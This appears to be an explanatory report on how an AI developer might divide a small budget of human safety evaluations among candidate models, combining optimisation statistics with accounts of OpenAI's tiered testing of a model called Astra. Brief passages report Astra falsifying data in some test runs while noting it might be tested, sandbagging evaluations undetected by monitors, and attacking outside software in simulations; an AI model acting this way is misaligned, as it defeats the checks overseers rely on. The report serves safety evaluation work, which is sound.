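# Allocating a fixed budget of human safety evaluations when automated checks screen candidate AI models

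## What has to be decided, and in what terms?

Allocating human safety evaluations means deciding which AI models people should test, and for which dangers, when a developer can pay for only a few such tests. A developer of large language models usually has several models to judge. Training produces checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in the run. Engineers fine-tune these in several ways and then add different instructions and filters. A *candidate model* is any one of the versions that the developer must choose among or clear for release. An *objective* is one quantity on which the developer judges candidates, such as resistance to misuse in biology, honesty, or usefulness. Software can quickly score every candidate on every objective. Human tests are far slower and more expensive, but their results are usually what the developer wants to know.

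Engineers and statisticians have long worked on similar problems. An aerodynamic designer can simulate turbulent air in full detail or use a cruder simulation that averages over time and needs much less computation. Multi-fidelity optimisation is the study of how to combine the two. Expensive multiobjective optimisation covers designs that must do well on several counts when every measurement takes a lot of resources. A branch of statistics covers how to pick the best of several options using measurements that are easier to obtain but only approximate the result that matters. Whether any of these methods help with AI models depends on exactly what the developer is trying to decide, so a numerical example is useful.

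### Twenty candidates and a budget of 1,000

Suppose a developer has 20 candidate models and three safety objectives: resistance to misuse in biology, resistance to misuse in cyberattacks, and honesty. Every test gives a score between 0 and 1, and a higher score means a safer model. The budget is 1,000 units.

| | Automated check | Human evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Cost for one candidate on one objective | 1 unit | 50 units |
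| Time until the result | 1 day | 10 days |
| Cost for all 20 candidates on all three objectives | 60 units | 3,000 units |

Checking everything automatically takes 60 units and leaves 940. That is enough for 18 of the 60 human evaluations needed for full coverage, with 40 units left over. Eighteen evaluations would cover six candidates on all three objectives, or 18 candidates on one objective each. The developer can run a human evaluation of honesty without running the other two. *Knowledge Gradient for Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Decoupled Evaluations* (Buckingham, Rojas Gonzalez and Branke, 2023) calls this arrangement decoupled. Because each evaluation can be chosen separately, there are roughly 900 trillion ways to allocate the 18, even if no candidate gets the same evaluation twice.

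The figures are deliberately round, but the price gap is plausible. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies how a manager should pick the best of several customer-service set-ups, using example prices of one cent for a language model's score and 20 cents for a human review. That review covers only a single case, however, and evaluating a whole model for safety costs much more.

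### What people measure and what software measures

A *human evaluation* here means expert red-teaming, an uplift trial or grading by experts. Red-teaming is structured testing to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, which is roughly the working definition in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025). That paper also notes that the field has not agreed on the scope of red-teaming or on criteria for judging the results. *Reality Check* (2025) separates expert red-teaming, in which people skilled in attacks or in the subject matter play the adversary, from versions that use the general public or software.

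An *uplift trial* is an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without the model's help. But according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), OpenAI has used "uplift" for changes in performance from one model version to the next, which is not a measurement of people.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) shows how much work a human trial can take. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to work with either the internet alone or the internet plus language models. The tasks modelled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial ran for eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions, which comes to nearly 24,000 participant-hours at full attendance. It produced one comparison and did not rank models, since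 participants could switch freely among models from three companies. In the group with language models, 5.2% completed the core sequence, against 6.6% of the internet group. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a modest hindrance and a large help. Treating the human result as the truth, as the 20-candidate case does, is therefore a generous simplification.

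An *automated check* is a test that software runs and scores without people. The scorer is often a *judge*, a language model or classifier that scores another model's outputs. In the 20-candidate case, the check is a *proxy*, a cheap measurement that stands in for an expensive one. Engineers would say the check has lower *fidelity*, meaning that it approximates the quantity of interest less closely than the expensive measurement does.

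Peherstorfer, Willcox and Gunzburger (2018), in *Survey of multifidelity methods in uncertainty propagation, inference, and optimization*, define a high-fidelity model (meaning a simulation) as one that is accurate enough for the task at hand. A low-fidelity model estimates the same output less accurately. For example, a coarse and a fine simulation of a tumour both estimate its growth. But an automated check may count how often an AI model refuses dangerous questions, while an uplift trial measures what people manage to do at a laboratory bench, and a refusal rate is not necessarily a rough estimate of laboratory success. Peherstorfer and colleagues allow that expert opinion and experimental data could be information sources in a broader sense, but every method they survey was developed for computational models.

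*Latency* is the time between starting a measurement and getting its result. If the developer runs its 18 human evaluations one after another, they take 180 days, and each result can guide the choice of the next evaluation. Running them all at once takes ten days, but then no result can guide the choice of another evaluation. *Heterogeneous Objectives* (Allmendinger and Knowles, 2021) expresses this kind of delay as formal budgets.

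A *surrogate model* is a statistical model, fitted to past measurements, that predicts unmeasured results with an uncertainty for each. In the 20-candidate case, it would use 60 automated scores and up to 18 human ones to predict the 42 or more missing human results. An *acquisition function* is a rule that then scores each possible next measurement by how much it should help.

*Calibration* is agreement between what an automated score predicts and what human evaluation finds. If a check is well calibrated, candidates it scores at 0.8 should average about 0.8 when people test them. Confirming this requires people to test some of the same material. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) argues that human labels are essential for LLM judges because a judge's bias can't be corrected without them. One way to get such labels is an *audit sample*, in which people evaluate randomly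 chosen cases regardless of their automated scores. In the 20-candidate case, these evaluations count toward the 18 available.

### Noise, shared bias, and bias that differs by candidate

How much human testing a proxy can save depends on how it goes wrong. Ao and colleagues write the relation between the two measurements as

$$E[F(k,x)] = E[Y(k,x)] + b_k(x)$$

where $F$ is the cheap score, $Y$ the human result, $k$ the candidate and $x$ the test case, such as one question or conversation. The term $b_k(x)$ is the bias. Take two candidates, A and B, to which people would give 0.80 and 0.70 for honesty.

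If the error is pure noise, the bias is zero and the automated scores scatter evenly around 0.80 and 0.70. Averaging repeated runs reduces this scatter. If a single run is typically off by 0.1 and the runs are independent, the average of 25 runs is typically off by 0.02, and 25 runs cost half as much as one human evaluation.

Now suppose the check adds 0.1 to every candidate's score. It gives A 0.90 and B 0.80, which is the right order, but if the pass mark is 0.75, B passes when it should fail. One accurate human evaluation would reveal the offset, and the developer could then subtract it from every score. Chaudhuri and Willcox (2026) point out in *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods* that a low-fidelity simulation can likewise be systematically off and still follow the trends of a high-fidelity one. Multi-fidelity methods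 exploit that correlation.

Bias that differs by candidate is much worse. Suppose the check scores A correctly at 0.80 but adds 0.2 to B's true 0.70, perhaps because fine-tuning gave B a fuller, more polished style. B then scores 0.90 and wrongly ranks above A. The order flips whenever the difference in bias (here 0.2) favours the weaker candidate and exceeds the true gap (here 0.1). Running the check more times doesn't correct the order and only makes the developer more confident in it. Ao and colleagues prove more generally that no procedure using only the proxy can guarantee finding the best option, however many scores it collects.

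Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that, when a judge compares answers in pairs, its verdicts cannot be used to determine how much of an answer's success is due to quality and how much to style. If every elaborately worded answer were better by some amount, and the judge's preference for elaborate wording were weaker by the same amount, the predicted verdicts would not change. In 48 sets of real verdicts, collecting 26 times as many comparisons did not help separate the two.

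How much this matters in practice depends on the judge. GPT-4o-mini preferred the elaborate answer in every pair with equal content, whereas correcting for elaboration made no difference with the frontier judges in the study. The frontier result is reassuring about elaboration bias but doesn't rule out other biases, and 20 candidates with different fine-tuning can differ in many other ways.

### Three goals for the same 18 evaluations

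Which models people should test depends on what the developer will use the results for. Kasy and Sautmann (2021), in *Adaptive Treatment Assignment in Experiments for Policy Choice*, contrast asking whether a programme has a significant effect with asking which programme has the largest effect. The two questions need different experiments. A developer also has a third goal, finding dangerous models.

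To choose the best candidate, the developer should concentrate evaluations on the leader and its close rivals. Kasy and Sautmann's rule gives each option a share of the next wave in proportion to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the current probability that the option is the best. If there is only one objective and three candidates have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, they would get 8, 7 and 3 of the 18 evaluations. The other 17 candidates would get none, which would not matter even if some were dangerous, as long as the developer never released them.

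If the goal is to find the dangerous candidates, most evaluations should go to those near the safety threshold. Locatelli, Gutzeit and Carpentier (2016), in *An optimal algorithm for the Thresholding Bandit Problem*, compare picking the best few to a contest and finding everyone above a threshold to an exam. In a near-optimal plan for the exam, the number of measurements each candidate gets is inversely proportional to the square of its distance from the threshold. With a threshold of 0.70, a candidate at 0.75 needs four times as many evaluations as one at 0.80, and a candidate far above the threshold needs very few.

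The exam fits safety testing poorly in two ways. Locatelli and colleagues treat clearing a bad candidate and rejecting a good one as equally serious errors, which few developers would do. Their rule also relies on estimates of each candidate's distance from the pass mark. If those estimates come from a check whose bias differs between candidates, a dangerous model can look comfortably safe and never reach a human tester. Even a bias shared by all candidates, which is harmless in a contest, can move some of them across the pass mark in an exam.

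The remaining goal is to estimate one model's risk precisely, for instance because the developer has already chosen a model to release and has to document how dangerous it is. All 18 evaluations then go to that model, six per objective, and the developer learns nothing about the other 19. If the evaluations' errors are independent, the random error in each objective's average is about 2.4 times smaller than in a single evaluation.

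Higbee (2026) observes in *Experimental Design for Policy Choice* that most advice on designing experiments assumes the aim is precision, which can lead to worse decisions when the aim is to choose a policy. Higbee reworked Progresa, an experiment that paid families to keep children in school, as if its purpose had been to choose the best subsidy. By Higbee's estimate, redesigning the second wave for that choice would have cut regret, the shortfall from the best possible policy, by as much as 70%, or about 1.5 percentage points of graduation. However, the proof that the method is optimal holds only as both waves of the experiment grow large, and 18 evaluations is a small sample. The warning about purpose therefore applies here more than the size of the gain does.

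### When no candidate is best at everything

Choosing "the best" candidate assumes a single score. With several objectives, one candidate *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. If one model scores (0.9, 0.5) on two objectives and another scores (0.6, 0.8), neither dominates the other. The *Pareto front* consists of the results of all candidates that no other candidate dominates. Each of these two models' results is on the front unless a third candidate dominates that model.

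Optimisers often measure progress towards the front by *hypervolume*, which *The Hypervolume Indicator* (Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete, 2020) defines formally. With two objectives, it is the total area covered by rectangles drawn from a reference point, here the origin, to each model's scores. The rectangles for the models at (0.9, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.8) have areas of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and they overlap in 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, so the hypervolume is 0.45 + 0.48 − 0.30 = 0.63. A model's *contribution* is the amount the hypervolume would fall without it, which is 0.15 for the first model and 0.18 for the second. With three objectives, the rectangles become boxes and the area becomes a volume.

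The choice of reference point affects the ranking. The model at (0.6, 0.8) covers more area on its own than its rival when area is measured from the origin. If the reference point moves to (0.5, 0), which gives no credit for the first 0.5 on the first objective, that model covers 0.08 and its rival covers 0.20. *Dominance Move* (2017) gives an example of a similar reversal between two sets of solutions, where one set leads by 44 to 40 from one reference point and trails by 48 to 49 from another.

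Hypervolume also does not account for minimum standards. *Good Enough is Better* (2025), on the design of alloys, treats meeting a list of requirements and pushing out the Pareto front as separate campaigns, and the distinction matters for safety. Adding a third model at (0.8, 0.7) raises the total area from 0.63 to only 0.67, and this contribution of 0.04 is the smallest of the three. Yet the third model is the only one that a developer requiring at least 0.65 on both objectives could release.

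## How do AI developers decide today which models get human testing?

AI developers use automated checks to help decide which models people should test, but they rely on written policies and committee judgement, not formal optimisation. One such policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). It defines two levels for each. A model at the *High* level could significantly increase the risk from an existing route to severe harm (thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage). A model at the *Critical* level could open up a new route to such harm. OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing models at either level, and also while developing Critical ones.

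### OpenAI's two tiers of tests

OpenAI first runs automated tests, which it calls Scalable Evaluations, on every model that the policy covers. Each test is a proxy for a dangerous capability and has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI sets in advance as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from across the company, reviews the results. It can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold and recommend safeguards. If the scores are low, it can conclude that the model hasn't and recommend nothing further. Or it can ask for a Deep Dive, which may include expert red-teaming, laboratory studies or assessment by an outside organisation. OpenAI's leadership then accepts or rejects the recommendation.

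Human testing of a model is therefore optional whatever its scores. Even a model with high scores may get none, because the group can go straight to recommending safeguards. OpenAI says it now releases better models more often and needs tests that can keep pace, with "periodic deeper dives" to validate those tests.

An earlier filter determines which models get the automated tests. OpenAI's policy covers every frontier model it plans to release externally, but a fine-tuned or compressed version of a model already judged to be below High ordinarily needs no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain in capability. A developer with 20 fine-tuned versions of one model could skip testing most of them under this rule. The exemption makes sense for capability, but two versions with the same knowledge of virology can still differ in honesty or in how readily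 they refuse a dangerous request.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European legal requirements, keeps the same two tiers and runs alongside the older policy. It states more explicitly that some automated tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that a high score does not establish that it has. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule this out. A developer that uses a check this way can tolerate false alarms more easily than misses. After a false alarm, it gathers more evidence or applies unnecessary safeguards, but after a miss it may do neither for a model that is over the threshold.

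### How OpenAI escalated its tests of Astra

In summer 2026, OpenAI had to apply the policy to Astra, which it was still developing. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after expert assessments and internal evaluations from the previous few days, the company could not rule out that Astra had Critical capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI tightened its security, paused internal work with Astra that did not meet the new requirements, and planned further tests with government agencies and AI safety organisations. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary, and the company was holding back its largest planned training run. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded from further benchmarks and expert-led assessments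 that Astra had Critical capability, and the company released the model two days later.

The two tiers overlapped in practice. Experts were already involved by the first announcement. OpenAI imposed stricter controls 25 days before it decided that Astra was Critical, when later tests could still have shown that the controls were unnecessary.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's release safety document, shows why automated scores alone were hard to interpret. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. OpenAI suspected the score was inflated because Astra might have seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different published one and used that instead. On a new set of flaws disclosed after Astra's training data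 ended, its success rate was 31.5%.

In the expert-led assessments, OpenAI's specialists had Astra try to attack a widely used browser and an operating system. They supervised for safety and validated the results but were not allowed to offer ideas, because the aim was to test what the model could do alone. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser. The experts then found that this build lacked some of the public version's security protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public version. An automated check that recorded only whether the attack worked would have counted the first attempt as a full success.

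The outside evidence was less clear. According to OpenAI, the security company Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, up from 34 for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to hardened systems. Irregular may have used a stricter meaning of "hardened", or its targets may have been more difficult. The *Preparedness Framework* leaves such conflicts to "holistic judgment" and gives no weights for combining different kinds of evidence.

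The Safety Advisory Group relied on automated tests to judge two models cheaper than Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, below Critical in cybersecurity, and OpenAI reports no expert-led attack exercise for either. On the newly disclosed flaws, Sol's best success rate was 5.5% and Luna's was zero. With gaps that large, using scarce experts on Astra looks reasonable. The below-Critical ratings do not carry over to later versions, though. In November, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Sol as Critical in cybersecurity. It also shows that OpenAI was still using the High and Critical levels three months after promising to "evolve" the *Preparedness Framework*.

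### Skipping tests that would not change the decision

OpenAI handled Astra's biological capabilities differently from its cyber capabilities. It compared the model's scores on four tests of practical laboratory knowledge with indicative thresholds, and Astra exceeded three of the thresholds. As a precaution, OpenAI therefore treated the model as High, and it noted that laboratory uplift studies might eventually change that conclusion.

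One of the three results depended on how OpenAI counted refusals. Astra correctly answered 63% of the questions on tacit laboratory knowledge, below the 80% threshold. But it declined to answer many of them, and a determined user might get correct answers to the questions it refused. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score rose to 90%.

A new uplift trial before Astra's release would probably have changed little, because OpenAI already rated the model's predecessor as High in biology and had the corresponding safeguards in place. Finding a large uplift would have confirmed the rating, and the company would have needed very convincing evidence of no uplift before removing the safeguards.

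Decision theorists call the benefit of a measurement its *value of information*. A measurement has value only to the extent that its result might lead to a better decision. If $a$ is an action, such as releasing a model with or without extra safeguards, $U(a)$ is how good the outcome is, and $y$ is the result of a trial, then

$$\text{value of information} = E_y\big[\max_a E[U(a)\mid y]\big] - \max_a E[U(a)]$$

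The first term is the expected outcome if the developer chooses the best action after seeing the trial's result, and the second is the expected outcome if it has to choose now. If every possible result would lead to the same action, the two terms are equal and the trial has no value for the decision.

In the simplest case, only one kind of result would change the developer's plan. The evaluation is then worth $p \times G$, where $p$ is the probability of that result and $G$ is the average gain from changing the plan when it occurs. The human evaluation in the 20-candidate example costs 50 units. If it has a 25% chance of changing the plan, it is worth running when the average gain exceeds 200 units. If the chance is 2%, the average gain has to exceed 2,500 units.

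Anthropic applies an informal version of this reasoning. According to its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), the company evaluates several snapshots of a model but may omit uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier of capability, because the trials are unlikely to change its risk assessment (a small $p$ in the notation above).

The argument is reasonable but incomplete because it leaves out $G$. A trial with a 0.1% chance of changing the plan is still worth 50 units if the change would avert a loss of more than 50,000, and the potential harms here are very large. A trial might also be unlikely to change the assessment either because the model is almost certainly safe or because the trial is too imprecise to settle the matter. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, for example, could not distinguish a modest hindrance from a more than twofold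 improvement. Expecting such an imprecise result gives a developer a reason to run a better trial or to add safeguards without one, but no evidence about whether the model is safe.

OpenAI used a similar shortcut for GPT-6 Luna, although the tests that it skipped were automated. It did not run the Critical-level biology tests on Luna because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all the High-level ones. This assumes that a model that is weaker on the easier tests will also be weaker on the harder ones. The models that did take the harder tests do not follow such a neat order:

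| Critical-level test | Threshold | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging of viral shells | at least 0.600 | 0.529 | 0.528 | 0.534 |
| Effects of mutations on a protein | at least 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.273 |
| Entry of coronaviruses into cells | at least 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.463 |
| Evolution of a virus that infects bacteria | at most 9.40 | 11.35 | 12.58 | 12.9 |

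Astra, the most capable of the three overall, leads on only one test, and the oldest model comes closest to the threshold on the last test. Some of these differences are small enough to be noise. Exempting Luna was probably safe because GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of all four thresholds, most by a wide margin. The same shortcut would be much riskier if the reference model had fallen just short of them.

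### How much time and how many people human testing takes

Developers publish little about what human evaluation costs. The figures that they and their outside testers do give are mostly panel sizes and dates:

| Work | People | Time | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised attack on a browser | Not given | 29 hours, then 12 more, of the model's running time | OpenAI |
| Supervised attack on an operating system | Not given | Within 12 hours of the model's running time | OpenAI |
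| Expert scores for comparison on three biology tests | 36, 19 and 12 experts | Not given | OpenAI |
| Survey to help set thresholds for new biology tests | 14 outside experts | Not given | OpenAI |
| Workshop on biological threats | 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders | 2 days | OpenAI |
| Attempts to break Astra's safeguards | Four private companies | Not given | OpenAI |
| Apollo Research's tests for deception and sabotage | Not given | 3 days | OpenAI |
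| Outside biology assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra | Not given | 18 days from access to final report | SecureBio |

The hours for the two attacks measure how long Astra ran. They exclude the time experts must have spent preparing the targets and supervising and validating the attacks, and OpenAI gives no total for that time. It also doesn't give staff hours or fees for the four companies that tried to break the safeguards.

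Much of the human effort in the table went into building automated checks rather than testing a particular candidate. For example, SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, had already reported the scores of 36 virologists on one virology test. OpenAI used those results to set its threshold at 31%, roughly the score of the 80th-percentile expert. This work is needed only once per test, and developers can then run the test on every later model with little extra effort. But a test becomes less informative as models improve. OpenAI is considering retiring two of its four High-level biology tests because the latest models score too well for the results to be informative, and replacements will need new experts.

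The best available guide to the cost of an uplift trial is its labour hours. At an assumed $25 an hour, the nearly 24,000 participant-hours in the trial by Hong and colleagues would cost about $600,000, excluding laboratory space, materials and supervision.

Automated testing isn't always cheap either. OpenAI estimates that one portion of its automated attempts to break Astra's safeguards used computing equivalent to 200,000 hours on an A100, an older Nvidia AI chip. This excludes the computing for the models that carried out the attacks. At an assumed price of $1 an hour, the 200,000 hours would cost $200,000, a third of the figure for the trial participants. A single run of a question-and-answer test costs far less, so the 50-to-1 price ratio in the 20-candidate example is plausible for simple checks but not for an intensive automated search.

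Short deadlines can also limit what testers learn. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could read its written reasoning directly for two of them. In one simulated task, Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs, but it often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

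SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the best-documented timetable. SecureBio received access on 26 October 2026 and delivered preliminary findings four days later. By then it had found that an early version of the model, with its separate filters switched off, rarely refused requests to help evade the screening of dangerous genetic material. OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. SecureBio received updated release candidates on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. The quick preliminary findings were useful because OpenAI still had time to change the model. The ten-day delay in the 20-candidate example is therefore about right for a contracted assessment but much too short for an eight-week laboratory trial.

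Outside assessments are not always human evaluations. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested whether Astra would attack outside software projects while trying to solve a difficult cybersecurity exercise. According to OpenAI, other language models simulated all the responses from the tools that Astra used. In these simulations, Astra attacked outside projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not say whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The institute had designed the test in response to recent incidents in which models attacked real projects. Allocating effort in response to incidents, rather than by following the highest automated score, can find problems that existing checks do not cover.

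### Budgets, error rates and competing objectives

The *Preparedness Framework* calls for tests with high precision and high recall. Precision is the share of flagged models that have the dangerous capability, and recall is the share of models with the capability that the test flags. OpenAI gives no target for either and no estimate of what its tests achieve. Recall matters more when the tests determine which models people examine. With a recall of 90%, one dangerous model in ten would go unflagged, and if people never examine unflagged models, the developer has no direct way to notice.

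A model might also score low on purpose (sandbagging). OpenAI found that Astra could underperform on evaluations when instructed to, without the company's monitors detecting it. This is not evidence that Astra tends to sandbag. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, evaluators should either find a way around sandbagging or assume a conservative upper limit on the model's true score, much as OpenAI did when it counted refusals as correct answers.

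OpenAI's two frameworks contain a few partial priorities for testing, but they set no budget for human evaluation and have no general rule for dividing it between objectives. OpenAI tests biological capabilities before chemical ones because the potential harm is greater. To handle the risk that models will manipulate people, it relies mainly on monitoring after release, and it describes its approach to assessing that risk as exploratory. With Astra, the company's experts concentrated on cybersecurity, where the model was close to the Critical level, rather than biology, where it had fallen short of all four Critical thresholds. That resembles the statistical advice to measure most where a candidate is close to the pass mark, although OpenAI does not present it as a rule.

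The gap matters when several candidates need human testing at once. Suppose that 7 of the 20 candidates exceed the indicative thresholds for misuse in both biology and cyberattacks and also have worrying honesty scores. Testing all seven on all three objectives would take 21 human evaluations, and the budget allows 18. Under OpenAI's policy, the Safety Advisory Group could request a Deep Dive for any of them, but the policy does not specify which three evaluations to drop.

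## How do optimisation methods choose the next expensive measurement?

A developer that wants 21 human evaluations and can afford 18 could use an acquisition function to decide which three to drop. The standard approach when measurements are expensive is *Bayesian optimisation*, which Palazzolo, Binois and Giraldi (2026), in *MF-SCBO*, set out as a loop:

1. Fit a surrogate model to all the results so far.
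2. Use it to compute the acquisition function for each possible next measurement.
3. Make the measurement with the highest value.
4. Add the result to the data and return to the first step, until the budget runs out.

### Predicting scores that nobody has measured

The usual surrogate is a *Gaussian process*. It describes each candidate's unknown score with a bell curve and specifies how the scores vary together. The user supplies two functions before seeing any results. The prior mean $\mu(x)$ is the expected score of candidate $x$. The covariance function, or *kernel*, $k(x,x')$ is large if candidates $x$ and $x'$ should get similar scores. For an aircraft wing, $x$ would be a list of dimensions, and the covariance would shrink as two designs became less alike, at a rate set by a parameter called the length scale.

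Suppose the developer has tested a set of candidates $X$ and obtained results $y$, with random error of variance $\sigma^2$. Buckingham and colleagues give the standard formulas for the updated mean and covariance after $N$ results:

$$\mu_N(x) = \mu(x) + k(x,X)\,\big(k(X,X)+\sigma^2 I\big)^{-1}\,\big(y-\mu(X)\big)$$

$$k_N(x,x') = k(x,x') - k(x,X)\,\big(k(X,X)+\sigma^2 I\big)^{-1}\,k(X,x')$$

In the first formula, $y-\mu(X)$ lists the differences between the test results and what the developer expected. The inverse matrix gives noisy results less weight and prevents two tests of nearly identical candidates from counting as fully separate evidence. The term $k(x,X)$ then uses each difference to adjust the prediction for candidate $x$, in proportion to how similar $x$ is to the candidate that produced the difference. The second formula starts from the uncertainty before any testing and subtracts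 what the tests have removed. Setting $x'=x$ gives the variance of the prediction for $x$.

For example, take two checkpoints, A and B, from the same training run. The developer expects each to score 0.60 for honesty, with a standard deviation of 0.20 and a correlation of 0.8 between their scores. A human evaluation with a standard error of 0.10 gives A a score of 0.80. The prediction for A rises only to 0.76, because the evaluation might have overestimated A's honesty. The prediction for B also rises, to 0.73, because the scores are correlated, even though nobody has tested B. A's standard deviation falls to 0.09 and B's to 0.14.

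The results $y$ do not appear in the second formula, so a developer can calculate how much a test would reduce the uncertainty before running it. But the calculation relies on the kernel being right. Users usually estimate the length scale and similar settings from the same data, and Palazzolo and colleagues warn that poor settings produce poor models. In the 20-candidate example, users might have only six human results per objective from which to estimate these settings.

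### What a single measurement is worth

The most common acquisition function is *expected improvement*, the average amount by which a candidate should beat the best score so far, counting a failure to beat it as zero. Jiang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Converge Then Diversify*, give the formula for quantities to minimise. When higher scores are better, it becomes

$$\text{EI}(x) = \sigma_N(x)\,\big[z\,\Phi(z)+\varphi(z)\big], \qquad z = \frac{\mu_N(x)-y^*}{\sigma_N(x)}$$

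where $y^*$ is the best score so far, $\sigma_N(x)$ is the standard deviation of the prediction, and $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal curve. If the best score is 0.80, a candidate with a prediction of 0.78 and a standard deviation of 0.02 has an expected improvement of 0.0017. A candidate with a lower prediction of 0.70 but a standard deviation of 0.15 has one of 0.023, about 14 times as much. The second candidate will probably disappoint, but it has a much better chance of being far ahead.

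The *knowledge gradient* instead measures the expected rise in the highest prediction:

$$\text{KG}(x) = E_y\big[\max_{x'} \mu_{N+1}(x')\big] - \max_{x'} \mu_N(x')$$

Here $y$ is the unknown result of testing $x$, and $\mu_{N+1}$ is the prediction after the developer sees $y$. This is the value-of-information formula for a developer who only has to decide which candidate to recommend, and who recommends the one with the highest prediction.

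Suppose the leading candidate has a well-established score of 0.75, and a rival has a predicted score of 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.10. A human evaluation of the rival, with a standard error of 0.10, has a 24% chance of raising its predicted score above 0.75. When that happens, the predicted score ends up 0.042 above the leader's on average, so the expected gain from the evaluation is 0.24 × 0.042, or about 0.010. An evaluation with no error would have an expected gain of 0.020.

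The two rules suit different release policies. Expected improvement gives credit only if the tested candidate itself turns out to be better. The knowledge gradient also gives credit when testing one checkpoint reveals that a similar, untested one is probably the best, so the final recommendation may be a model that no person has tested. An engineer can build and test the recommended turbine afterwards, but a developer that won't release an untested model would have to reserve part of the budget for a final evaluation or take the maximum over tested candidates only.

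### Measuring objectives one at a time

With several objectives, the developer has to choose which candidate to test and which objective to measure. Buckingham and colleagues give the example of turbine design, in which engineers calculate efficiency with one kind of simulation and mechanical stress with another. One objective is worth measuring more often than another if it is cheaper to measure, or if it is harder to learn because its results are noisy or vary sharply between similar designs.

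Their rule, the cost-weighted multi-objective knowledge gradient, adapts the formula above in four steps. First, it combines the objectives into a single score, using nonnegative weights $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_M$ that sum to 1. The utility of candidate $x$ is $\lambda\cdot f(x) = \lambda_1 f_1(x)+\dots+\lambda_M f_M(x)$, so a decision-maker who cares only about honesty would give honesty all the weight.

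The next step is to work out how one result changes the predictions. Each objective has its own Gaussian process, so a result $y$ for objective $m$ on candidate $x$ changes the predicted utility of every candidate $x'$ as follows:

$$\lambda\cdot\mu_{N+1}(x') = \lambda\cdot\mu_N(x') + \lambda_m\,\frac{k_{N,m}(x',x)}{k_{N,m}(x,x)+\sigma_m^2}\,\big(y-\mu_{N,m}(x)\big)$$

Measuring one candidate on one objective changes the prediction for another candidate. The change is the product of the weight on that objective, the similarity between the two candidates (after allowing for noise) and the difference between the measured and predicted results. An honesty test of one checkpoint can therefore change the predicted honesty of similar checkpoints, but not their predicted resistance to misuse in biology.

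The developer does not know $y$ in advance, so the third step averages over its possible values and subtracts the best predicted utility available now. The fourth averages over the weights, because the developer may not know which trade-off it will eventually want, and divides by $c_m$, the cost of measuring objective $m$:

$$\alpha(x,m) = \frac{1}{c_m}\,E_\lambda\Big[E_y\big[\max_{x'}\lambda\cdot\mu_{N+1}(x')\big]-\max_{x'}\lambda\cdot\mu_N(x')\Big]$$

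Suppose one model has predicted scores of 0.9 for honesty and 0.5 for biology, and another has 0.6 for honesty and 0.8 for biology. A decision-maker who puts more than half the weight on honesty prefers the first, and anyone else prefers the second. Averaged over all weightings, the best predicted utility is 0.775. Suppose the first model's true biology score is either 0.3 or 0.7, with equal probability, and a human test would reveal which. The average would become 0.756 if the score is 0.3 and 0.813 if it is 0.7, so the expected rise is 0.0094. If the model's true honesty score is either 0.8 or 1.0, an honesty test has an expected rise of only 0.0021. At equal prices, the biology test goes first. If the biology test costs 50 units and the honesty test costs 10, the expected gains per unit are 0.00019 and 0.00021, so the honesty test narrowly goes first.

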